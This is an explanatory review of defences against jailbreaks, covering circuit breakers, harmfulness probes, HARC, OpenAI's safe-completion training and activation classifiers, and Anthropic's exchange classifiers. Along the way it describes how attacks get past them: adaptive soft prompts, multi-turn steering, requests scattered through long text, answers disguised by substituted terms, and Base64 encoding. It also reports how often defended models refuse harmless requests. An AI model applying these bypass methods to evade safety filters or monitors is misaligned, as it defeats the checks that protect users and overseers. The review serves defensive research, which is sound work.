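The simplest output-keyed measure leaves the generator unchanged and checks the pictures it produces. Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker that encoded each finished picture and blocked it if the encoding was too close to any concept on a fixed list of unwanted ones. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Rando, Paleka and colleagues found that the list covered sexual content but not violence or gore. A violent picture would therefore get through even if the user asked for it plainly. The checker had a gap in coverage, as a list of forbidden words might.

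People who run the model themselves can also switch the checker off. When the model runs on a company's servers, users have to find a picture that the checker misjudges to get past it. Park and colleagues point out that such classifiers sometimes block harmless pictures too.

In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) instead trained an image model on ratings of its own pictures. The model draws several pictures for each prompt, and a scoring model rates how well each one matches the request. If the prompt looks unsafe, the scoring model compares the pictures with a version of the prompt shifted towards safe content, so safer pictures score higher. Nudity detections fell from 646 to 15, and training on nudity prompts alone also reduced other kinds of inappropriate content. However, the prompt still determines which standard the pictures are judged by. If the scoring model failed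 to recognise an unsafe prompt, it would give high scores to pictures that depicted the request faithfully.

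## Do defences keyed to the answer withstand attacks they were not trained on?

Circuit breakers for language models are roughly analogous to DUO for image generators, since both train on the unwanted output instead of the requests that lead to it. Zou and colleagues contrast them with input filters, which try to keep attacks from reaching the model, and with adversarial training, which teaches the model to resist particular attacks. Circuit breakers are meant to remove the model's ability to write harmful answers, however the attacker asks.

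Zou and colleagues argue that a model writes an answer in many steps and an attacker has to keep it on course through all of them, whereas detecting an attack is a single yes-or-no decision. They also rely on the claim behind the hypothesis's fourth prediction, that a harmful answer's hidden representations don't depend on the attack that led to it.

### How circuit breakers work

The training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original on two collections of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains text that the model should handle as before, such as ordinary conversations. At step $t$ of $T$, training minimises

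$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\max\big(0,\ \cos(x_{\text{harm}},\, x^{0}_{\text{harm}})\big) \;+\; \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\big\|x_{\text{keep}} - x^{0}_{\text{keep}}\big\|$$

- $x_{\text{harm}}$ and $x_{\text{keep}}$ are the model's hidden representations of text from the two collections, and $x^0$ marks the original model's representations of the same text.
- $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.
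- $\alpha$ sets the overall strength of the training.

The first term is the rerouting loss. Suppose the original model represents a token of a harmful answer as (3, 4). If training moves it to (4, 3), the cosine similarity is still 0.96. At (4, −3) the new vector is perpendicular to the old one and the loss is zero, so turning it further does not reduce the loss. The later layers now receive a vector unrelated to the one used to continue the answer. The second term, the retain loss, keeps other representations where they were. Training begins with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on both terms. Training took 20 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

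(When Zou and colleagues tried the loss from RMU, the unlearning method, on Llama 3 8B instead, the training failed to converge.)

Zou and colleagues used an uncensored language model to write the harmful requests and answers, and discarded any that closely resembled the requests in their tests. Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so a request in the training text could trigger a refusal before the training reached the representations it targeted. They therefore added examples that kept the harmful answer but left out the request, which cut the average attack success rate in six tests from 5.8% to 2.5%. Examples without a request can't teach the model to react to how someone asks, so this data is keyed to the output about as closely as training data can be.

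### Results on unseen attacks

Zou and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. For comparison, they included a version of Mistral that other researchers had trained to resist GCG, a program that searches for gibberish suffixes. The table shows attack success rates for some of the ten tests and the average over all ten.

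| Attack | Mistral, original | Mistral, trained against GCG | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3, original | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR (rewriting) | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Translation | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
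| Soft prompt | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Edited hidden representations | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The model trained against GCG withstood GCG well, but PAIR still succeeded against it 59.9% of the time. Circuit breakers did slightly worse against GCG and much better against most of the other attacks, as we would expect if they depended less on the form of the attack. The comparison isn't exact, because the GCG-trained model also had simpler instruction training.

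The fall from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 comes mostly from four attacks that need the model's weights or control over the start of its answer. Their average success rate fell from about 75% to 6%. The average for the five attacks that use readable text fell from 13.5% to 2.6%, so the original model was already fairly resistant to the kinds of prompt that chatbot customers could send. Zou and colleagues also used some of HarmBench's ready-made attacks to choose their training settings, so they developed the defence with some knowledge of attacks.

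Circuit breakers reduced usefulness only slightly. Scores on tests of knowledge and conversation fell by less than 1%. Among 500 harmless requests from real users, Llama 3 refused 2.2% without circuit breakers and 6.2% with them, while Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, refused 20.6%.

Circuit breakers also worked on a model that accepts images. Adversarial images, altered pixel by pixel to make the model comply, succeeded 91.0% of the time against the original model and 14.3% of the time against the version with circuit breakers. Its training included examples with images, but none that were adversarial.

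### Reading the representations instead of changing them

Zou and colleagues also tested a harmfulness probe, which left the model's weights unchanged. The probe was a small classifier trained to distinguish the model's hidden representations of harmful answers from those of other answers. It checked every token as the model wrote, and if it flagged one, a refusal replaced the answer. They set its threshold so it interrupted about as many harmless conversations as circuit breakers did.

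Across five tests on Llama 3, the average attack success rate was 32.6% without a defence, 6.8% with the better of two probes and 3.1% with circuit breakers. On Mistral, the figures were 80.6%, 14.3% and 11.2%, but the probe did slightly better than circuit breakers against soft prompts (13.0%, compared with 15.7%).

These results support the hypothesis's second prediction more broadly than the direction measurements by Chua and colleagues, which covered three kinds of jailbreak. The probe was trained on harmful answers but on none of the attacks, yet it stopped most of the harmful answers they produced. The model's hidden representations must therefore have contained a usable signal of harm while the model was writing those answers.

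However, these attackers didn't know about the probe, so they didn't try to evade it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks have since defeated detectors that read hidden representations, although a rebuilt detector held up better.

### Which harms did the training cover?

A defence keyed to the answer needs training examples that cover the harmful answers, even though it doesn't need examples of every way to ask for them. To test how much this coverage matters, Zou and colleagues divided their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate Llama 3 model on each and tested every model on all six. Each model was well protected against the category it was trained on. Its protection against another category depended largely on how similar the two were. Training on the broad category of harmful and illegal activities protected against other harms better than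 training on cybercrime did. With Mistral, protection depended less on which category was used for training.

So output-keyed training has its own coverage problem, as DUO did with violence, though probably an easier one. A developer can list the kinds of answer a chatbot should never give, even if the list is long and disputed, but can't list every way of asking for them. Still, an undisguised request could succeed if it sought a kind of harm that the training data omitted.

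### Stronger attacks

The first challenge came within months in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, where Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated the soft-prompt test with a better search. The attack's success rate rose from the reported 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3. It reached 100% on both models when they also checked several answers to each request and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful.

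The same attack also reached 100% on three ordinary models, so it doesn't show that circuit breakers are weaker than refusal training. But the result contradicts the claim that circuit breakers remove the ability to write harmful answers. The models still had that ability, as O'Brien and colleagues also found when they retrained circuit-broken models on encyclopedia text.

Ordinary text can get past circuit breakers too. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that an adaptive text attack succeeded 100% of the time against circuit breakers on HarmBench. They tested 12 defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. They blame the original tests, which used fixed collections of known attacks or weak searches that took no account of the defence.

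An attack that a defence "was not trained on" can mean two things. The attacks in Zou and colleagues' tests were new to the defence, but most had been designed for other models, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for whatever this particular defence missed. Nasr and colleagues class circuit breakers with defences trained on examples of known attacks and compare the failure of these defences to similar failures in image recognition. But Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers, so a narrow choice of attack prompts can't explain why circuit breakers failed.

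People can also get past these defences through ordinary conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to talk with protected models. One was Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 in which Zou and colleagues had combined circuit breakers with other controls on the model's representations. In Zou and colleagues' own tests, only soft prompts had succeeded against Cygnet. The human testers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests, and each success took 16.5 minutes on average.

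Li and colleagues warn against comparing 70.4% directly with 0%, because up to three people could try each request over many turns of conversation. But the testers also succeeded more often against Cygnet than against Llama 3 with circuit breakers alone, even though Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better. A low success rate for one kind of attack therefore doesn't reliably predict a low rate for another.

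Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) automated a similar approach in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, using a language model to lead the conversation gradually towards a harmful request. The attack succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original Llama 3 and 54.2% against the version with circuit breakers. The tests covered only ten harmful aims, and the success rate against circuit breakers ranged from 7.1% to 94.4% across them. The automatic judge also made mistakes. Even so, circuit breakers made little difference here, although they had cut average success by nine-tenths in single-turn tests. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations.

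The problem is still open. *TERM* (2026), which proposes a newer defence, describes generalising across families of attack as a central challenge.

### Linking harm to refusal

Chua and colleagues propose another way to use the response-side signal. They had found that some jailbreaks register as harmful without producing a refusal, and that others register only during the answer. Their method, HARC (short for "harmfulness and refusal coupling"), trains the model so that the harm and refusal signals rise together at both places. For a harmful prompt, the prompt-side loss is

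$$L = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the hidden representation at the last token of the request, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the hidden representation at the last marker before the answer, and $m$ is a target of 0.5. If a persona prompt gives a $p_{\text{harm}}$ of 0.6 and a $p_{\text{ref}}$ of 0.1, the harm term is zero and the refusal term is 0.4, so training raises $p_{\text{ref}}$. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises either similarity when it is above zero.

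A response-side loss does the same with the average representation over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two further terms train the model to refuse harmful prompts and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's. Because training changes the hidden representations, Chua and colleagues remeasure the directions every 200 steps.

HARC was compared with several other methods on four kinds of jailbreak. A language model graded each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the average was rescaled so that 0 means every answer was a clear refusal and 1 means every answer complied fully. This score is reported as an attack success rate, but it isn't the share of attacks that worked. A model that answered every request with a general warning would score 0.25. The table gives this harm score and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model refused.

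| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: harm score | Llama: harmless refused | Qwen 2.5 7B: harm score | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Further refusal training | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 5.7% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |

On Llama, circuit breakers reduced harm somewhat more than further refusal training did. They barely changed the number of harmless prompts refused, while further refusal training more than doubled it. These results fit the hypothesis, as do those for requests disguised as programming tasks. On those requests, further refusal training made both models slightly worse than the originals, and circuit breakers made both slightly better.

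Circuit breakers were much less effective on Qwen, reducing the harm score only from 0.632 to 0.509. This may be because of how Chua and colleagues retrained them. They used different harmful examples from those Zou and colleagues used, and they had to change the settings for Qwen because the original ones hardly worked. Even so, a method that works well on one model may need considerable adjustment on another.

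HARC did well on both models, and on versions about ten times larger. Its main weakness was again requests disguised as code, where its harm scores were 0.290 on Llama and 0.340 on Qwen. These requests produce little signal along either direction, so the training has little to strengthen. Chua and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks, and circuit breakers had also looked strong before anyone tried such attacks on them. The researchers found that someone with access to the weights could undo HARC by retraining the model on about 160 harmful examples.

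### Prompt-side or response-side training?

The HARC study's most informative evidence on the hypothesis comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. If keying a measure to the output were the main advantage, response-side training should have protected the models better than prompt-side training. The table shows the average harm score for three of the four jailbreaks. Every version in the table also included the ordinary refusal examples and the term that preserves harmless answers.

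| Training | Llama: harm score | Llama: harmless refused | Qwen: harm score | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coupling | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| Prompt-side coupling only | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| Response-side coupling only | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
| Both | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

On Llama, the two kinds of training reduced harm about equally, since a difference of 0.007 from a single training run is not meaningful. On Qwen, prompt-side training reduced harm more. Prompt-side training also led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts on both models, although the hypothesis predicts more such refusals from input-keyed measures. Combining the two kinds reduced harm no further than prompt-side training alone, but gave the lowest over-refusal rates.

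The results for individual attacks also don't fit a simple output-side advantage. The harm score for PAIR was higher with response-side training (0.110) than with prompt-side training (0.080). Response-side training should have been particularly useful against PAIR, because its rewritten requests didn't register as harmful on Llama until the model began to answer. For requests disguised as code, response-side training did better than prompt-side training on Llama (0.220, compared with 0.270) but worse on Qwen (0.330, compared with 0.270).

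One explanation is that training changes how the model represents requests. After Llama was trained with both losses, its prompt-side readings for PAIR's rewritten requests moved close to those for plainly harmful ones. Prompt-side training can therefore make the model represent disguised requests more like direct ones, even when their wording was not in the training data, rather than only strengthening whatever signal they already produce.

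However, the ablation doesn't cleanly compare input-keyed and output-keyed defences, because all the versions learned to refuse harmful prompts from ordinary examples, so none depended on the answer alone. The harmful prompts in the training data were also paired with refusals, so the response-side loss appears to have acted on the opening tokens of refusals. Circuit breakers train on harmful answers, which keys the measure to the output more directly. A fairer test would be to train one model with circuit breakers on harmful requests alone and another on harmful answers alone, then attack both adaptively.

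### Does the same answer always look harmful?

Each token of the answer attends to the prompt, so the hidden representation at position $i$ and layer $l$, $x_i^{(l)}(p, r)$, depends on both the prompt $p$ and the answer $r$. Zou and colleagues' argument holds only if, for a harmful $r$, changing $p$ has little effect on the features that circuit breakers act on.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by taking the final harmful answers from five successful conversations and feeding each one back to the model after different amounts of the conversation. They also trained a classifier on the hidden representations of harmless and harmful single-turn answers. It correctly classified more than 99% of tokens in examples it hadn't seen.

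The classifier tended to label fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful when more of the conversation came before it. With the whole conversation included, the answer's representations were closer to those of harmless answers than harmful ones. When a direct harmful request replaced the conversation, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose sharply, although the answer was identical. The pattern appeared in both the original Llama 3 and the version with circuit breakers.

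Five conversations are a small sample. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that their classifier may have responded to some other difference between its single-turn training examples and these long conversations. That possibility hardly matters for circuit breakers, because they learned from similar examples and failed on the same conversations. The preceding text was enough to change how the model represented the answer, so the attacker didn't need to hide anything in the answer itself.

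Circuit breakers can also react before the model has written anything. In one test, Zou and colleagues wrote the opening words of a harmful answer themselves and tracked the model's hidden representations, which changed sharply while the model was still reading those words. When they disguised a key word in the opening, the change came only after the model had begun to write. The circuit breaker worked in both cases, but in the first it reacted to text the researchers had supplied, much as an input-keyed measure would.

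Circuit breakers don't isolate the effect of keying a defence to the answer. Zou and colleagues removed requests from some of the harmful training examples, but they applied the rerouting loss to the user's text as well as the answer, which they say makes the defence more robust. Some of its success may therefore come from recognising harmful requests.

A filter that reads only the text of the answer would be independent of the prompt, as Zou and colleagues hoped their representations would be. It would always classify the same text the same way, whatever conversation had led to it, but it could miss encoded answers.

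## What happened when companies moved safety from the request to the answer?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both shifted safety measures in their products from judging the request towards judging the answer. OpenAI changed what it rewards a model for during training, and Anthropic changed the filters around the model. Both companies' new measures still take the request into account.

### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

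In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues described safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 in place of the refusal training it had given o3.

In the first of two training stages, an existing reasoning model receives each prompt with OpenAI's policy on the subject and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model discards the unsafe answers. The new model then learns from the remaining examples without seeing the policy text, so it must learn to apply the policy from memory. These examples include full answers, general answers that leave out restricted details, and refusals that give a reason and suggest alternatives.

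In the second stage, the new model writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

Here $s$ is a safety score from 0 (a serious violation of the policy) to 1 (full compliance), and $h$ is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. An answer can get a high $h$ by doing what the user asked or by offering something else useful.

Suppose a user asks how car thieves work, which OpenAI's policy allows a model to answer only in broad terms. The graders might score four possible answers like this:

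| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for stealing a car | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Broad overview, with advice on protecting a car | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

The safe overview gets the highest reward, and the bare refusal scores almost as low as the full instructions. Because the reward is a product, a riskier answer can still score highest if it is useful enough. If the safe overview were less useful, with an $h$ of 0.5, the overly detailed answer would score higher.

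Under OpenAI's old policy on illegal activity, the model refused any request that too closely resembled one for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the model considers whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". But the request still counts, so if a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to someone else.

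GPT-5 handled the pyrotechnics question that o3 had answered in full by withholding the numbers and pointing to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data.

### Comparing the two kinds of training

GPT-5 and o3 differ in design, training data and general ability, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the safety training. Yuan and colleagues therefore also trained two versions of a smaller reasoning model. Both had the same design, amount of safety training and non-safety data, but one was trained to refuse and the other to use safe completion.

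The researchers tested both versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers to dual-use prompts, and the two versions were about equally safe on harmless prompts and on malicious ones. This fits the hypothesis, since a measure keyed to the answer should help most when the prompt doesn't reveal the user's intent. The safe-completion version did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think these extra failures were mostly minor.

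Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy. On a safety scale where 1 would mean that every answer was safe or borderline safe, the safe-completion version averaged 0.90 and the refusal version 0.87. The safe-completion version also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers. The difference in helpfulness was much larger, with reviewers finding the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version's answer in 30%.

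Helpfulness on malicious prompts, as scored by an automated grader, rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. But a bare refusal scores 1 and a response that only explains the danger scores 2, so refusals that explain the danger may account for much of the gain.

On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the two versions were about equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. GPT-5 was considerably safer than o3 on the same prompts, and 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Some of the difference in severity probably comes from the new training, because the controlled comparison also found milder failures across the wider set of prompts. But GPT-5 is a more capable model, so comparing the two production models isn't enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

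### Did safe completion make jailbreaks harder?

The study doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks, because its test prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic. The new reward may also not be enough to stop jailbreaks, because the graders score only the answers to prompts in the training set. Grading the answer changes what the model learns from each of those prompts, but it doesn't widen their range. A model can therefore learn to answer them safely and still give a harmful answer to a disguised request unlike any of them.

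OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests in which attackers adapt their approach over a conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, resisted these attacks about as well as its recent predecessors.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a large improvement. The table shows how often each model avoided giving unsafe help on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. OpenAI tested the models without the filters it uses in its products.

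| Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The comparison favours Astra. OpenAI had other AI models write these prompts to get past GPT models, so the earlier models' low scores partly reflect the test's design. A critical post about the system card, *GPT-6 Astra*, points out that Astra had the advantage of coming later.

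However, half of the prompts in each row came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. OpenAI doesn't give separate scores for that half, but even if all of Astra's failures were on those prompts, it would still have resisted about 95% of them in the first row and 83% in the last. So Astra also resisted most prompts from at least one attacker it hadn't trained against, though the two attackers may have used similar methods.

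OpenAI attributes the improvement to adversarial training. If GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also had safe-completion training, as OpenAI's continued use of the term suggests, that training missed many disguised requests, and training on more kinds of request closed much of the gap. This supports the hypothesis's claim about coverage, but it also suggests that covering more inputs can work better than the hypothesis implies. OpenAI doesn't say how it graded the answers to the attack prompts, so the two kinds of training may have worked together.

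Over-refusal rose only slightly. On biology requests, Astra's safety score on dual-use prompts rose from 91.1% to 97.0%, while the share of harmless requests it accepted fell from 98.9% to 97.8%. Astra also resisted attackers who adapt over several turns better than earlier models did, but *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's worst-case success rate was still far from 100%.

### Why judging the answer alone failed

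Anthropic's earlier system had one filter for the prompt and another that read only the answer. Both were language models Anthropic had trained on synthetic examples, following a written "constitution" about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past these filters.

One kind of attack breaks a harmful request into pieces, scatters them through a long harmless text and has the model put them back together, so the prompt filter receives only the pieces. The other kind has the model disguise its answer, for example by replacing sensitive terms with innocent ones defined in the prompt. A reader could get past the library's output rule in the same way by first naming each character in the novel after a cake. An answer that identified the culprit as "the lemon drizzle" would pass a filter that didn't have the list of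 cakes.

These disguises also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that combined a scattered request with a disguised answer on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 32.3% under one attack, and 49% under the other. An attacker would therefore get worse information, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

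The exchange classifier that replaced both filters first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it. It reads each batch together with the prompt, including any list of cakes. A scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts reassembling it. Anthropic's existing prompt filter already worked well when it was given the answer too, so there was no need to train a new kind of classifier. The new system took about 50% more compute to run because the old answer filter had been a smaller model.

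### How much better was the exchange classifier?

Anthropic offered rewards of up to tens of thousands of dollars to anyone who found a single method that worked on eight questions about such weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the earlier system and two in 226,000 to the exchange classifier.

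These counts are too small to settle the comparison. The earlier system had 0.0187 serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries and the exchange classifier had 0.0088, so the ratio of the two rates is about 2.1. A rough 95% interval for the ratio is

$$2.1 \times \exp\!\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{13}+\tfrac{1}{2}}\right)$$

which runs from about 0.5 to 9.4. The exchange classifier could be nine times better or only half as good. If it had been no better than the earlier system, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries on average, and they would still have found two or fewer about a fifth of the time. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats queries as independent, while a single skilled tester can send thousands of related ones.

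The earlier system also guarded a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this affected the comparison much, because earlier work had found that the strength of the classifier matters most.

Testers also looked for methods that worked on all eight questions. They found four against the earlier system and one against the exchange classifier, nearly the same rate per query. The one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, while the other four took 27 hours on average, but a single case is weak evidence of how long the next would take.

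Anthropic then built two systems based on exchange classifiers that used less compute. In one, a small classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% to a larger one. Testers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to this system, and one in about 198,000 queries to the other, which is described below. Together, the three exchange-classifier systems had eight in about 993,000 queries. The earlier system's rate was 2.3 times as high, with a 95% interval from just under 1 to 5.6. This is better evidence of a real improvement, but Anthropic changed the tests for the two later systems. It replaced four of the questions, gave testers the old ones to practise on and changed the rewards.

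These tests mainly measure whether it helps to read the prompt and the answer together. None of them directly compares safety measures keyed to the input with those keyed to the output, because the earlier system already checked both.

### Probes in production

The Anthropic system that needs the least computation relies on a probe, which adds very little because it reuses hidden representations the guarded model has already calculated to write its answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small language model.

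At each token, the probe multiplies the hidden representations from every layer by learned weights and adds the results to get a score. A high score means the exchange looks harmful. Training the probe is awkward because each example has only one label for the whole exchange, and a harmful answer often begins with a harmless introduction. If training treated every token of that answer as harmful, the probe would learn to give ordinary openings high scores.

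Cunningham and colleagues' solution is to average the scores over the last 16 tokens and weight each position's training loss by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$. Suppose the averaged scores at three points in an answer are −3, 0 and 3. The weights are then about 0.2%, 4.7% and 95%, so almost all the training signal comes from the point that looks most harmful. In a harmful exchange, the probe can call the introduction harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless one, a single confident alarm receives most of the weight and a large penalty, which discourages false alarms.

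The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, almost matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two worked better together than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Because the attacks were recorded, nobody had adapted them to the probe.

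In the production system, the probe watches every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The decision depends on a weighted average of their scores. Anthropic ran the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. An earlier published version of Anthropic's filters had refused 0.38%. The new system cost about a fortieth as much to run as the original exchange classifier.

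The 0.05% doesn't show how many of the flags were mistakes, since some of those queries may have been harmful. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about dangerous biology or chemistry, so the rate for a microbiologist could be much higher.

In about 1,700 hours of testing, testers found one serious vulnerability in this system, after 30 hours of work. No one found a method that worked on all eight questions. Paid testers hadn't found such a method for the two-classifier system either, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. So the failure to find one for this system shows that it is hard to find, but doesn't rule it out.

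### What does reading the answer add?

OpenAI added similar probes, which it calls activation classifiers, to its filters with GPT-5.6. If the probes detect signs in the model's hidden representations that it may be about to write something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check reviews the content, then blocks the answer or resumes it. A topic filter also passes conversations about biology or cybersecurity to a reasoning model, which decides whether an answer is too dangerous to show.

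OpenAI tested the monitoring system on difficult examples that it should have flagged, and reports separate detection rates for prompts and answers.

| Subject | Prompt | Answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

Checking the answer caught slightly more cases than checking the prompt on both subjects. If the overall figure counts cases flagged by either check, as seems likely, the answer check caught 58% of the biology cases that the prompt check missed, but only 23% of the cybersecurity cases it missed. Code for testing a system's defences can look the same as code for attacking it, which may be why checking the answer helped less in cybersecurity. OpenAI doesn't report false alarms for these checks, so the answer check may have caught more cases partly by flagging more overall.

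Outside testers had much more success against OpenAI's full system than Anthropic's paid testers had against its probe-based one. In every round of testing, the UK government's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 that worked across many cybersecurity requests. These often took only hours to develop and didn't seem to make the model less capable. The institute had help that ordinary attackers lack, including access to the monitor's reasoning and live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks, but the institute expected to find similar ones. The results don't show that Anthropic's system is stronger, because the two tests covered different subjects and the testers could see different amounts of information.

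OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on data-centre chips to search automatically for GPT-5.6 jailbreaks. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so this attack didn't reduce performance the way Anthropic found that disguising answers did. With blocking on, the jailbreak's success rate was 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI patched the system against it.

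OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes putting more of the next model's protection into the model itself. Four private testing companies then found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, although OpenAI found new methods in its own searches and patched them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK institute's work, Davies reports that the institute's testers had broken every leading system they tried, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. Davies found little relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists jailbreaks, and credits the gains to developers' work on safeguards.

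These systems also produce false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards get in the way of legitimate users, and estimates that they block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. When the research group SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, the system refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed only 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%.

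An answer that is harmless for one person to have can be dangerous for another, so OpenAI now also adjusts its safeguards according to who is asking. Accounts it considers risky get stricter refusals, while security professionals it has vetted can get help that other users can't. OpenAI tested Astra on requests for working demonstrations of how to exploit a software flaw, which defenders use to decide what to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of these requests under ordinary access and 92% under vetted access.

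## What else could explain why adversarial prompts work?

Gaps in coverage would explain why a reworded request gets past a refusal, but so would several other faults. A successful jailbreak doesn't show which fault is responsible, so researchers need results that one explanation predicts and another doesn't.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt for which refusing would go against the first two kinds of training. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model's general training covers far more varied text than its safety training, so the model can understand kinds of request that its safety training never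 included.

Mismatched generalisation is almost the same as the hypothesis's claim about coverage. Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. When the request and the answer were both in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 34% of 32 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, apparently because it couldn't read Base64. The more capable model was easier to attack because it had learned to read a format that its safety training had missed.

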